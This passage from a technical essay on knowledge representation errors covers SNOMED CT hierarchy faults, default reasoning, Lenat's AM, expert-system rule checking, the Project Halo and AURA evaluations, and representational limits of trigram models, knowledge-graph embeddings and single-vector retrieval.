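The same reasoning goes wrong if someone picks the wrong category from a triple. Suppose a modeller defines amputation of the arm as an amputation located in an "arm structure" when it should be "entire arm". Every finger structure is a hand part and therefore a hand structure, and every hand structure is an arm part and therefore an arm structure. The classifier then infers that amputating a finger is a kind of arm amputation. The 2007 version of SNOMED CT implied this, so a search for patients who had lost an arm would have included people who had lost a finger. Every step in the inference is valid, and the cause is hard to find by hand because a handful of statements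 among several hundred thousand can produce such an error.

It seems fair to call this a representation error, even though a modeller who picks the wrong category has entered wrong content, because SNOMED CT makes that mistake easy. The triples can express the difference between removing a finger and removing an arm, but they have no explicit "part of" relation. A modeller has to convey that relation by choosing correctly among three similar categories every time.

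In *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT*, Héja, Surján and Varga (2008) compared SNOMED CT with DOLCE, a general scheme of basic categories, and found "kind of" links mixed with other relations, mostly "part of". In *Getting the foot out of the pelvis*, Rector, Brandt and Schneider (2011) examined how SNOMED CT classified common diagnoses needed for two practical projects. They found that it placed the arteries of the foot in the abdomen, classified diabetes as a disease of the abdomen, and failed to classify myocardial infarction (a heart attack) as ischaemic heart disease, the group of conditions caused by poor blood supply to the heart.

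Rector and colleagues traced the anomalies to their sources, changed the suspected cause and reran the classifier to check that the change had the intended effect and no others. Most of the anomalies were systematic, and the anatomical ones came from faults in SNOMED CT's general patterns, including its triples. Diabetes is a different case. It affects the whole body, but a rule that assigns diseases to the region containing the affected organ will presumably put it in the abdomen, because it involves the pancreas. The heart attack problem was an acquisition error, because SNOMED CT could have expressed the link but did not contain it.

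The formal definitions caused some of these problems by spreading each mistake to every concept that depended on it. They also made repair easier, because correcting a mistake at its source usually corrects similar problems elsewhere. Rector and colleagues spent less than three person-months on their work and estimated that a small team could check the whole list of common diagnoses in under two years.

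Faults remain, and Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, measured what they do to searches. They collected 407 missing and 48 incorrect "is a" links that experts had confirmed and that were still uncorrected in the September 2023 edition. They then searched the health records of about seven million people in the United States. If the link from a narrower concept c₁ to a wider concept c₂ is missing, a search for c₂ finds this share of the patients it should find:

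recall = |N(c₂)| / |N(c₁) ∪ N(c₂)|

SNOMED CT had no link from "osteoarthritis of knee" to "arthritis of knee", so a search for the wider term returned 47,552 patients instead of 660,907, a recall of about 7 per cent. An incorrect link makes a search return too many patients. SNOMED CT listed "finding of thought content", a general heading, under the narrower "disturbance in content of thought". A search for the disturbance returned 212,681 patients, but would have returned only eight without that link.

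These are among the worst cases. The missing link from "inflammatory carcinoma of breast" to "inflammatory disorder of breast" hid only 34 patients out of 60,272. Hao and colleagues also report that the median recall across the missing links was significantly below 1, but this is less informative than the individual counts, because a missing link can never raise recall above 1. There are probably far more such defects than the 407 the study used. In earlier work, the same group's software had flagged 3,228 possible missing links, and an expert confirmed 89 of a random sample of 100, which would suggest nearly 2,900 real ones. By September 2023, maintainers had added 368 of the 812 missing links that earlier studies had confirmed.

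The confusion between "kind of" and "instance of" occurs in Wikidata, an open knowledge base that volunteers edit. Brasileiro, Almeida and colleagues looked for it in *Applying a Multi-Level Modeling Theory to Assess Taxonomic Hierarchies in Wikidata* (2016). In one of their examples, Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, is an instance of "computer scientist", which is an instance of "profession", alongside "plumber" and "dentist". If an editor also enters "computer scientist" as a subclass of "profession", then every computer scientist is an instance of "profession", and Berners-Lee is a profession. This is an acquisition error, because Wikidata has a separate relation for each meaning, unlike SNOMED CT with "part of", and removing the one incorrect link stops the inference.

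### Defaults and exceptions

Most everyday knowledge consists of useful rules with exceptions, such as "a disease of a part is a disease of the whole." Elephants have four legs, but an elephant that has lost a leg is still an elephant. Many early representation systems handled exceptions with defaults. A concept passed its properties down to everything below it, and any lower concept could cancel a property that did not apply.

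Working out which of two conflicting properties applies can be difficult. David Touretzky, who developed a mathematical theory of such systems in the 1980s, gave the example of Clyde, a royal elephant. Elephants are grey, but royal elephants are an exception. A program that follows the shortest path through the network correctly concludes that Clyde is not grey, because "royal elephant" is closer to him than "elephant". If someone then adds a direct link recording that Clyde is an elephant, which is true but already implied, both paths have the same length and the program may report that he is grey. A better rule for comparing paths can fix this, since the network still records that royal elephants are a kind of elephant.

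Ronald Brachman raised a more basic objection in *"I Lied about the Trees"* (1985). The title comes from a riddle about a large grey animal that has a trunk and lives in trees. The answer is an elephant, and the teller admits to having lied about the trees. Brachman argued that if every property is a default that can be cancelled, a system can describe what is typical of a thing but cannot define what counts as one.

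A quadrilateral is a polygon with four sides. If a system treats the number of sides as only a default, someone can enter a triangle as a quadrilateral with an exception for the number of sides, and the system has no grounds for rejecting it. The system also cannot recognise a new four-sided polygon as a quadrilateral, because having the typical properties of a category does not guarantee membership.

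SNOMED CT's classifier can place myocarditis under carditis only because being an inflammation located in a heart structure is both necessary and sufficient for carditis. If modellers could cancel the location, carditis might occur outside the heart, and an inflammation of the heart might not be carditis. People would then have to enter every link in the hierarchy by hand, and the classifier could not check any of them.

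Cancellation also makes it impossible to build new descriptions out of old ones, which Brachman saw as its most serious problem. The meaning of "an elephant with three legs" should come from the meanings of its parts, but it can't if the system can cancel the three legs too. Brachman still saw a use for defaults, since nobody has an exact definition of an elephant and "typically has four legs" is worth recording. But a system that also classifies things has to keep its defaults separate from its definitions.

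### A representation that suits one subject by luck

A representation can also work well at first for reasons its designer has not noticed. In the mid-1970s, Douglas Lenat built AM, a program that looked for interesting mathematical concepts. It started with just over a hundred elementary concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for creating new concepts and judging their interest. AM produced the natural numbers, multiplication, prime numbers and the conjecture that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, but it found little of value after that.

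Lenat and John Seely Brown explained both the success and the decline in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). AM stored each concept as a short function in the programming language Lisp and often created new concepts by making small changes to the code. One of its functions tested whether two lists were equal. If either input was a single symbol or the empty list, it checked whether the two were identical. Otherwise, it applied this rule:

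equal(x, y) = equal(first(x), first(y)) and equal(rest(x), rest(y))

Here first(x) is the first item of the list x, and rest(x) is the list of the remaining items. AM could generalise the test by dropping the first condition:

new(x, y) = new(rest(x), rest(y))

The new function removes one item from each list until at least one list is empty, and it returns "true" only if both run out together. It never compares the items, so for simple lists it tests whether they have the same length, an idea that leads directly to numbers.

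Deleting part of a program seldom produces anything useful. Lenat and Brown argue that it did in AM because Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so a small change to a short Lisp function often yields another meaningful mathematical idea. As AM moved away from its starting concepts, Lisp no longer matched the concepts the program was searching for. Its definitions became longer, and a random change was more likely to produce nonsense.

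Lenat met the same problem when he tried to make a program discover new heuristics. AM's heuristics were long pieces of Lisp, and small changes to them rarely produced a useful rule. In AM's successor, EURISKO, he broke each heuristic into many small named parts, so that a small change to the code would again make a small change in meaning.

This explanation came after the fact. A direct test would run AM's heuristics on the same mathematics in a less suitable notation and count the useful concepts they produced. In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna had also questioned whether the published accounts matched what the program did. Still, the list example shows how the proposed mechanism would work and why the same heuristics could be productive early on and not later. AM's difficulty was a representation error that blocked acquisition. Lisp can express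 any computable concept, but AM was unlikely to reach later discoveries through small changes to its code.

### Why a richer language is not a free remedy

If a representation cannot hold a distinction, a more expressive language may be able to, but reasoning in that language can take longer. Brachman and Hector Levesque showed this in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (1984). They compared how long a program needs, in the worst case, to decide whether one description is always a special case of another in two small languages for describing categories. SNOMED CT's classifier has to make this kind of decision repeatedly.

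The smaller language can combine descriptions and express conditions such as "has at least one child" and "all of whose children are lawyers". A program can compare two descriptions in it in time proportional to the square of their length. The larger language adds one feature, which restricts a relation to things of a certain kind, as in "all of whose friends who have a child are doctors". With that feature, every known method of comparing descriptions takes exponential time in the worst case.

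Suppose that all of Ann's friends who have a child are doctors, and that all of her friends whose children are all lawyers are doctors. It follows that all of Ann's friends are doctors. The first statement covers friends with a child, and the second covers friends with no children, because "all of their children are lawyers" is true when there are none. Neither statement is enough alone, so a program has to do the extra work of considering the two cases separately. With 20 independent choices of this kind, there can be 2^20 combinations, or more than a million.

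The word "or" also requires reasoning by cases. One alternative to SNOMED CT's triples would use it to define a heart disease as a disorder located in the heart or in a part of the heart. This definition states the intended meaning directly and would give SNOMED CT a real "part of" relation. But in Seyed and colleagues' preliminary tests on several reasoning programs, a version that combined such definitions with the triples was the slowest to classify on every program.

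They also describe a cheaper solution, which adds a rule about how two relations combine:

has locus ∘ part of ⊑ has locus

Under this rule, a disorder located in part of a structure is also located in that structure. Myocarditis is then a kind of carditis without any use of "or". To stop the rule from applying to pancarditis, modellers use a separate relation, "has locus entire", for disorders of a whole organ. Rules of this sort were later shown to fit in EL++, a language in which classification takes polynomial time, so the work grows as a fixed power of the input's size. Researchers had earlier believed that such rules made reasoning intractable. How much harder classification becomes in a richer language therefore depends on which features the language adds.

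An explicit "part of" relation also lets modellers state rules that the triples cannot express, because the triples have no relation for such rules to refer to. For example, modellers could state that if a body part is on the left, any larger structure it belongs to is also on the left, provided that structure has a side.

A language can also make more of a subject explicit by including its underlying principles. SOPHIE, a program for diagnosing faults in devices, reasoned from how the devices physically work, and it could use the same knowledge to predict their behaviour and to find broken parts. MYCIN lacked this kind of causal knowledge. But Bobrow and colleagues judged in 1986 that systems that reasoned this way were usually too slow for large practical problems, because they reached a solution in very small steps. Computers have become much faster since then, but when each yes-or-no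 choice doubles the work, a thousandfold increase in speed allows only about ten more choices in the same time.

Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil argued in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation* (1991) against limiting a language to keep it fast. They said such limits can make it useless for real work, because people still need the excluded concepts and have to handle them by other means. They also objected to judging a system by its worst case, which may rarely arise in practice. SNOMED CT's triples support the first point. They work in one of the simplest logical languages, but only because modellers maintain three categories for each body structure and choose correctly among them. Users complain that the result is cumbersome to browse and search.

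## Errors in getting knowledge from experts into a hand-built system

A knowledge base contains only what people manage to enter, however expressive its language. Bobrow and colleagues describe the knowledge in the usual kind of expert system as mostly a stock of ready-made tactics for solving problems. Errors can enter when experts put these tactics into words or when engineers encode them. Both steps are also slow, a problem called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, a term closely associated with Feigenbaum.

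### Where the bottleneck comes from

Experts often cannot state what they know. Paul Compton and R. Jansen came to this view in the 1980s from experience with GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests. They argued that when experts explain a conclusion, they are partly making up a justification from features of the case at hand, not reporting how they reached it. If an engineer turns that justification into a general rule, the rule may fit that patient but misclassify others.

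The engineer usually starts out ignorant of the field as well. According to *Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993), a developer generally has to become a "near-expert" in the subject, whereas in many other kinds of software a programmer can work from a specification. Often no program has done the task before, so nobody has written a specification. Experts are usually scarce or expensive.

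A new rule that corrects one case can also cause an error in another case that the system used to get right, and this becomes more likely as the number of rules grows. GARVAN-ES1's builders kept a database of the cases that had led to changes, and tested later changes against them.

### What a checking program can find

Software can detect some of these faults automatically. Take three rules about substances dissolved in water:

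1. If a substance is a strong acid, then it is a strong electrolyte.
2. If a substance is a strong electrolyte, then it splits completely into ions (charged particles).
3. If a substance splits completely into ions, then its solution conducts electricity well.

Small changes to this set produce the standard faults:

- **Contradictory rules.** Someone adds "if a substance is a strong acid, then it is not a strong electrolyte". Two rules now have the same condition and incompatible conclusions.
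- **Redundant rules.** Someone adds "if a substance is a strong acid and contains chlorine, then it is a strong electrolyte". Rule 1 already covers every such substance. The extra rule does no harm until someone corrects one of the two and forgets the other.
- **Circular rules.** Someone adds "if a solution conducts electricity well, then the substance is a strong electrolyte". An engine that works backwards from "strong electrolyte" can now go to conduction, then to ions, then back to "strong electrolyte", and never stop.
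- **Missing rules.** Someone deletes rule 2. No rule now concludes that a substance splits into ions, so rule 3 can never apply, and the conclusion of rule 1 leads nowhere.

A program can find all of these without any knowledge of chemistry. O'Keefe and O'Leary call them anomalies rather than errors because some are intentional. For example, some expert-system tools allow conflicting rules in order to offer several conclusions.

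Now suppose that an engineer mishears the chemist and writes "weak acid" in rule 1. The three rules still pass every check, because they form a chain with no contradiction, redundancy or loop, and the system recognises every name in them. But the system now concludes that vinegar splits completely into ions, which is false. The checking program misses this error because it compares rules only with one another, not with the facts they describe. It also cannot show that a knowledge base is complete. It can detect a gap in a chain of rules, but if nobody has entered anything about a topic, there is no chain to inspect.

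Some checkers also use knowledge of the subject. TEIRESIAS, a companion program to MYCIN, used it to examine new rules as people added them. In O'Keefe and O'Leary's example, a description of a living room is probably incomplete if it lacks a couch and probably wrong if it includes a bathtub. But someone has to supply these expectations and keep them up to date, and they can also be wrong.

Once a person notices a false answer, tracing its cause is fairly easy. *Knowledge-Level Debugging*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives a method that requires only yes-or-no answers about the subject. In its example, someone has typed the wrong switch into one rule of a knowledge base about house wiring, and the system concludes that a lamp is lit when it is dark. The user asks how the system reached that conclusion and sees the rule it applied,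 which requires that the lamp is working and has power. The lamp has no power, so the user asks how the system concluded that it did. This leads back along the wires to a rule that one wire is live if a second wire is live and switch 3 is up. In the actual house, both conditions are true but the first wire is dead, so the rule must be false.

A similar search finds missing rules. If the system fails to reach a true conclusion, the user looks for a rule that should have produced it and picks a true condition of that rule that the system could not prove. The user repeats the search with that condition, and so on, until no suitable rule exists, and then adds one.

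Both searches assume that the engine reasons correctly and that the vocabulary is adequate. A user can add the fact that a switch is down only if the system can describe a switch as down. Neither search can begin until someone who knows the subject notices a wrong answer.

### The Halo pilot

In 2002, Vulcan, a company owned by Paul Allen, began a thorough test of how well engineers could transfer a body of knowledge into a computer system. It paid three teams to encode 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook, then tested their systems on an exam that none of the teams had seen. Vulcan's long-term aim was a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer new questions across the sciences. The teams came from Cycorp, which maintains Cyc, a very large knowledge base of everyday facts; Ontoprise, a German company; and the research institute SRI International, working with the University of Texas at Austin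 and Boeing.

Vulcan chose the material to avoid some difficult problems, such as reasoning about uncertainty and reading diagrams. The pages covered calculations with chemical formulas, reactions in water and chemical equilibrium, and by one count contained nearly 100 laws. After four months, Vulcan locked the three systems away and released 100 questions in the style of the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American school students take for university credit. The teams had two weeks to translate the questions into their own formal languages, and a committee checked that the translations did not add or remove information. Three chemistry professors then marked 168 parts, giving one mark for the answer and another for the explanation.

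| Team | Correct answers | Explanations | Who encoded the chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRI | 49% | 36% | Engineers working with four chemists |
| Ontoprise | 44% | 32% | Engineers |
| Cycorp | 37% | 24% | Engineers |

*A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry* (Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2004) reports these scores and equates SRI's 49 per cent with a 3 on the AP's five-point scale, enough for credit at some good universities. It calls the comparison approximate because the pilot covered only part of the syllabus and did not deduct marks for wrong answers. People also did some of the system's work when they translated the questions. An Ontoprise engineer encoded one question's description of methane reacting with oxygen as methane burning. That step required chemistry the system was supposed to supply, and the team recorded a concern about it.

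Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than either of the others, but the team could not show a measurable benefit from the extra content. Cycorp also lost some marks for reasons unrelated to chemistry. On multiple-choice questions, its system first tried to prove one option right and, if that failed, tried to prove the others wrong. It sometimes gave several letters as its answer, which earned no marks.

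Encoding cost each team roughly $10,000 a page, or about $700,000 for the 70 pages. At that rate, encoding a thousand-page textbook would cost $10 million.

### Why the systems lost marks

Before the examination, the project listed the ways such systems fail. Afterwards, it tried to assign every lost point to a type of failure. All three systems had modelling problems, which included false content, assumptions about chemistry that the engineers had not properly taken into account, and knowledge recorded at the wrong level of abstraction. All three languages, though, were expressive enough for most of the chemistry.

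Some of the errors suggest that the problem was acquisition rather than representation. Barker and colleagues recount that SRI's engineers entered the claim that only cations, positively charged ions, can be Lewis acids. This is false, since a Lewis acid is anything that accepts a pair of electrons, and some neutral molecules do so. The representation language could have expressed the correct definition. Angele and colleagues (2003), in *Ontology-Based Query and Answering in Chemistry*, also attribute most of Ontoprise's failures to modelling errors. In one case, a typing mistake stopped an explanation rule from working, and in another, nobody had encoded the topic.

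Other modelling errors are harder to classify. SRI's engineers assumed that any question asking for an ionic equation concerned chemicals in solution, but the examination included one about a chemical heated to 300°C. This looks like an acquisition error, because the team had designed a representation for solutions and could have used it to state when the assumption held. SRI's system also did poorly on abstract questions, such as ones about the properties of a typical member of a class of substances, although it did well on calculations about particular substances. If a knowledge base describes only particular cases, or describes the general case in a form the system cannot use, correcting individual facts will not help. That is a representation error, even if the language could express a better design.

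Ontoprise's engineers could express all the multiple-choice questions and about 90 per cent of those requiring a detailed answer, but only about 20 per cent of the free-form questions. Angele and colleagues explain that the engineers had failed to model the different ways that questions might require the chemistry to be used, not that they had forgotten the chemistry itself. For instance, the system could calculate a solution's pH from the constant that measures an acid's strength. But when a question about ascorbic acid gave the pH and asked for a constant, the system could not do the reverse calculation, even though it relies on the same chemical relationship.

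Another group of failures came from missing methods of reasoning. One question was how the two 3s in 3HNO₃ differ. The first is the number of molecules, and the subscript is the number of oxygen atoms in each. All three systems had enough information to tell them apart, but none had a procedure for comparing two concepts and listing the differences. Adding more chemistry knowledge or new categories would not have helped, so the fault is closest to an inference error.

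Another question that defeated all three concerned phenol, a very weak acid with a strength constant Kₐ of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. It asked for the pH of a very dilute solution, with a concentration C of 10⁻⁵, and whether the result was acceptable. The usual shortcut gives

[H⁺] ≈ √(Kₐ × C) = √(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸

and therefore a pH of about 7.4. This can't be right, because a pH above 7 means the solution is alkaline. The shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions that water itself produces, about 10⁻⁷ in the same units, which outnumber those from the phenol. Including them gives a pH just below 7. To answer in full, a system would have to recognise that its own method had failed and explain why. The UT-Austin Knowledge Systems Group, in *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, calls this inability to reflect on their own reasoning one of the systems' most intriguing shortcomings.

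A single label such as "modelling" therefore covers faults that need different repairs. A chemist could correct the rule about Lewis acids in a minute. Someone would have to redesign part of the knowledge base so that it could answer questions about typical substances, and a programmer would have to write a new procedure to compare the two 3s.

The kinds of error also cause one another. Barker and colleagues observe that much of the chemistry was mathematical or procedural and did not suit their language well, which was designed for stating facts. This mismatch and poor debugging tools slowed encoding, so gaps remained when the four months ran out. Each gap counts as an acquisition error because the language could have represented the missing content, but the awkward representation was part of the reason nobody entered it.

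### Did the chemists help?

SRI had the highest score and was the only team with chemists helping to build the knowledge base. The other two teams said they would use subject experts if they did the task again. Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo*, a later summary, identifies the engineers' poor understanding of chemistry as the main cause of failure.

Three teams are too few to establish this, and SRI also differed from the others in its language, reasoning program and working method. Its team started from 50 sample questions and worked backwards to the knowledge each required, while the others started mainly from the textbook. SRI's team also reused a library of general concepts, which made up perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the finished knowledge base.

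The false claim about Lewis acids came from SRI, the team that had chemists. Its chemists spent about six person-months condensing the 70 pages into a 35-page summary of terms and laws, and engineers spent about 15 person-months encoding it. The engineer who wrote the rule made a mistake that a chemist would not have made, and the chemists who later reviewed the work evidently missed it. Barker and colleagues conclude that domain experts should do the encoding themselves and that they need better tools for it.

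### Correcting one case at a time

Compton and Jansen had already proposed a way for experts to do this, called ripple-down rules. The expert waits until the system gets a case wrong and then adds an exception to the rule responsible, without ever having to state a general theory of the subject.

Suppose a program that recommends sports has the rule "if it is sunny and cool, play tennis". On a day that is sunny, cool, windy and humid, it recommends tennis, and the expert disagrees. The expert attaches an exception to the tennis rule, "if it is windy and humid, play squash". The program checks this exception only after the tennis rule has applied, so the exception cannot affect conclusions from other rules. The exception must also match the new case and none of the recorded cases that the tennis rule got right, so the expert cannot break those cases by fixing the new one.

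This approach deals with two causes of the bottleneck. The expert only has to justify a conclusion about a particular case, which Compton and Jansen thought was all that experts do when they explain themselves. The expert also does not need to know how the rest of the rules work, because each exception has a narrow scope. However, that narrow scope means the same exception may have to be added more than once. If wind and humidity also matter on warm days, and a different rule covers those days, someone will have to add the exception there after another mistake.

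Ripple-down rules resemble Meek's protocol for teaching a classifier, since both add one corrected case at a time and both reveal the same kind of representation error. Suppose two days have identical records, but the expert recommends tennis on one and squash on the other because the tennis court was flooded. No condition can be true of one record and false of the other, so the expert cannot write an exception until someone adds a field for the state of the court. Ripple-down rules make acquisition errors easy to repair as they appear, but the designer must still choose the features.

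Pacific Knowledge Systems sells a product based on the approach, and researchers have applied it to tasks such as labelling the parts of speech in a sentence. Commercial use suggests that people can maintain such systems, but it is weak evidence about how often the systems are wrong.

### Experts as authors

Vulcan's next phase tested direct authoring on a larger scale. *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) describes AURA, a system that let biologists, chemists and physicists enter textbook knowledge after about 20 hours of training. An author draws a diagram of concepts joined by labelled arrows, such as "cell – has part – ribosome", and AURA converts it into logic. The author can also mark a property as sufficient for belonging to a category. For example, if having a nucleus is marked as sufficient for a cell to be eukaryotic, AURA can automatically classify any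 cell with a nucleus as eukaryotic.

The experts took over most of the work of acquisition, but engineers still controlled the basic vocabulary and therefore much of the representation. The engineers built a library of general concepts, such as "attach" and "physical object", and a fixed set of relations. An expert who needed a new relation had to ask an engineer for it.

AURA also used guesses to fill in details that authors tend to omit. If a diagram contained two water molecules and the author marked them as the same molecule, AURA treated their hydrogen ions as the same too, even if nobody had recorded how many ions a molecule has. Such guesses are not logically valid and can cause inference errors, but Gunning and colleagues judged that they rarely went wrong and were well worth the risk.

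An outside company, BBN Technologies, ran the evaluation. In each subject, one experienced author who had worked with AURA's developers for many months encoded between 44 and 78 pages. AP teachers then wrote new questions. The biology knowledge base answered 47 per cent of them correctly and the chemistry one 18 per cent. For physics, the paper's chart shows 36 per cent, although its text gives a figure above 40.

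Chemistry did badly for two reasons. The first was an acquisition error: the author had tuned the knowledge base to a set of practice questions, on which it scored 73 per cent, and had neglected the rest of the syllabus. This resembles overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits its training examples but fails on new ones. The second was a representation error, because AURA had no way to enter the procedures that some questions required. The single score of 18 per cent does not separate the effects of the two errors.

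For biology, a follow-up experiment varied the time available. A newly trained biologist's knowledge base scored 21 per cent after about 120 hours and 60 per cent after 300. The experienced author also reached 60 per cent when limited to 120 hours. Only one person took part in each condition, and the newcomer was among the better performers, but an improvement this large suggests that most of the early failures were acquisition errors, since the representation could hold the missing biology once the newcomer had time to enter it. She reported that the extra hours had given her a much better understanding of the system.

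A team of three biologists in India produced an even better knowledge base from the same pages. They divided the pages among themselves and made one member responsible for combining the results. Their knowledge base answered 75 per cent of the new questions, against 47 per cent for the one built by the experienced author working alone. Gunning and colleagues caution that the working conditions differed too much to compare the authors' speed directly. Still, the result shows that biologists outside the development team could produce a good knowledge base after engineers from their own organisation had learned the system and trained them.

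Gunning and colleagues also report that newly trained authors with limited time scored 40 to 50 per cent, which they call equivalent to the 37 to 49 per cent scored by the engineers' systems in the Halo pilot. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the evaluators picked the newcomers' questions to suit AURA's reasoning abilities, whereas the pilot's examination included questions deliberately chosen to be beyond the systems' reach. The people who put the questions to AURA also knew the right answers, and they had to rewrite each question in simplified English, which often took several attempts.

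Giving authors more time would probably not have removed all the errors. Physics authors had trouble with forces because of known limits in AURA, and some physics questions led to searches too large for its reasoning method. No author's knowledge base scored above 80 per cent in any subject, even on the practice questions that authors could use to test their work.

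## What a learned model's encoding and architecture cannot express

AURA's engineers knew some of its limits in advance because they had designed its vocabulary. A neural network has no hand-written list of concepts, but its input encoding and model family can still prevent it from producing a right answer.

Saying that a model "cannot" do a task can mean three things. Strictly, it means that no setting of the parameters gives the right answers, so more data and longer training would not help. It can also mean that some setting works, but only in a model too large or too precise to be practical. Or it can mean that a model of ordinary size could do the task, but the input is in an awkward form and training tends to miss the solution. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and a low test score alone does not establish any of them.

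### Two targets outside the model family

A trigram model, the dominant kind of language model in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two words before it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use it for a short impossibility proof. Take two equally common unfinished sentences, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". In both cases the model has only the words "out of" to go on, so it gives "her mind" the same probability p after each sentence, and "his mind" the same probability q. Its average error rate is

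½(1 − p) + ½(1 − q) = 1 − (p + q)/2.

Since p and q add up to at most 1, the model errs at least half the time, even if it always writes "her mind".

Kalai and colleagues get the same figure from a more general theorem, which relates errors in producing answers to errors in judging them. Suppose that each prompt has C possible answers, of which exactly one is right. Then

error rate ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt,

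where opt is the lowest error rate that any model in the family could achieve as a judge, accepting an answer when its probability is above some threshold. A trigram model has to accept "her mind" after both sentences or reject it after both, and is wrong once either way. So opt is ½, C is 2, and the error rate is at least ½. The quantity opt plays the same part here as the approximation error in Bottou and Bousquet's sum, because it depends on the family and not on the data.

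A context that reached back eight words would fix this example, because the model could then connect "her" with "She". But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible eight-word sequences, and almost none of them would occur in training. Kalai and colleagues note that the data requirement grows exponentially with the length of the context, so lengthening it replaces a representation error with an acquisition error. The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, avoids this problem. Its attention layers let each position draw on any earlier position, so it can use the word "She" without a separate record for every sequence that might follow it.

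A similar limit turned up in models of knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as "Paris, capital of, France". In 2013 Antoine Bordes and colleagues published TransE, which represents each entity as a point in space and each relation as a fixed shift r. A triple scores well if adding the shift to the first point leads close to the second. For "borders", which holds in both directions, a perfect score for France (f) and Spain (s) requires

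f + r = s and s + r = f.

Adding the two equations gives 2r = 0, so the shift must be zero, and France and Spain must lie at the same point. Germany must lie there too, because France also borders Germany. The model therefore gives perfect scores to two false statements, "Spain borders Germany" and "France borders France".

The problem is less severe because TransE ranks candidates by distance and does not need exact matches. But the two distances for a symmetric pair always add up to at least twice the length of the shift, so any nonzero shift makes at least one of the two true facts score worse than it should.

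Later models changed the operation. ComplEx, from 2016, scores a triple with a product of complex numbers instead of a distance, so several neighbours can score highly without sharing a point. RotatE, from 2019, treats a relation as a rotation. A half turn applied twice leads back to the start, so RotatE can represent a symmetric relation such as marriage while keeping the two partners at different points. It still cannot fully represent borders, because an exact half turn from France leads to a single point, which Spain and Germany would have to share.

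### Search with one vector per document

Many search systems turn each document and each query into a single vector, a list of d numbers called an embedding. They return the k documents whose vectors have the largest inner product with the query's vector. The comparison uses only d numbers per document, however large the network that computes the vectors.

This limits which sets of documents a query can return. Suppose d is 2 and all vectors have length 1, as they do in nearly all current systems. Four documents A, B, C and D then lie on a circle, in that order. A query is another point on the circle, and it returns the two documents nearest to it. Any two neighboring documents can be returned together, but no query returns A and C.

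Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, extend this to any number of dimensions. They ask how large d must be if every set of k documents out of n is to be the answer to some query. They also require a margin γ, so that each document in the right set scores at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. The proof has four steps:

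1. Take two different sets, S and T. S contains a document i that is not in T, and T contains a document j that is not in S.
2. The query for S must score i above j by at least 2γ, and the query for T must score j above i by at least 2γ. This is possible only if the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart.
3. Balls of radius γ around all the queries therefore do not overlap, and all of them fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ.
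4. The small balls cannot have more volume in total than the large one, so the number of sets is at most (1 + 1/γ)^d.

Writing C(n, k) for the number of sets, this gives

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ).

With a margin of 0.1 and a million documents, the bound is 12 dimensions for pairs, 52 for sets of ten and 425 for sets of a hundred. Embeddings for web search usually have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096.

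The number of dimensions needed depends on the margin required. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, point out that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough if any positive margin, however small, is acceptable. Five dimensions are therefore enough to retrieve every pair of documents from a collection of any size. But for 50,000 documents, the construction guarantees a margin of only about 10⁻²⁰, which standard 64-bit arithmetic would lose in rounding.

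Bangachev and colleagues also prove that the best margin for all sets of k documents is about 1/(2√k), and that reaching a margin of that order takes a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k). A search system can therefore add many more documents with few extra dimensions, but it needs many more dimensions to return larger sets. For sets of a hundred, the best margin is about 0.05, so a margin of 0.1 is impossible in any number of dimensions, and the figure of 425 understates the difficulty.

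Real systems do not have to return every possible set of documents. Weller and colleagues mention QUEST, a test collection with 325,000 documents and 20 relevant ones per query. About 7 × 10⁹¹ different sets of 20 are possible, but QUEST's 3,357 queries test at most 3,357 of them. Weller and colleagues argue that users who combine conditions freely will ask for more and more of the remaining sets.

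To find the best that training could achieve, Weller and colleagues left out the text and adjusted the vectors directly to fit the right answers for every pair of documents, adding documents until the fit failed. For 100 documents they needed more than 18 dimensions, although the bound is only 4. A curve fitted to these results and extended far beyond them predicts failure at about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. These predictions depend on the training method. Bangachev and colleagues found that the sigmoid loss succeeded with far fewer dimensions than InfoNCE, the loss function Weller and colleagues used for their curve.

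Weller and colleagues then wrote a plain-English test called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that a person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a certain thing. Each query has two relevant documents, and the queries cover nearly all the pairs that 46 of the documents can form. The best embedding models struggled to place even 20 per cent of the relevant documents in their top 100 results. When the search was limited to those 46 documents, the best embedding model placed fewer than 60 per cent of the relevant ones in its top two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model given all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once, answered every query correctly.

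BM25, an older method that matches keywords, came close to a perfect score on the full test. It represents a document with a separate number for each word in the vocabulary, so it has far more dimensions. But it cannot recognise paraphrases, and its score on the small version fell by nearly 90 per cent when Weller and colleagues replaced words such as "glasses" with synonyms such as "spectacles".

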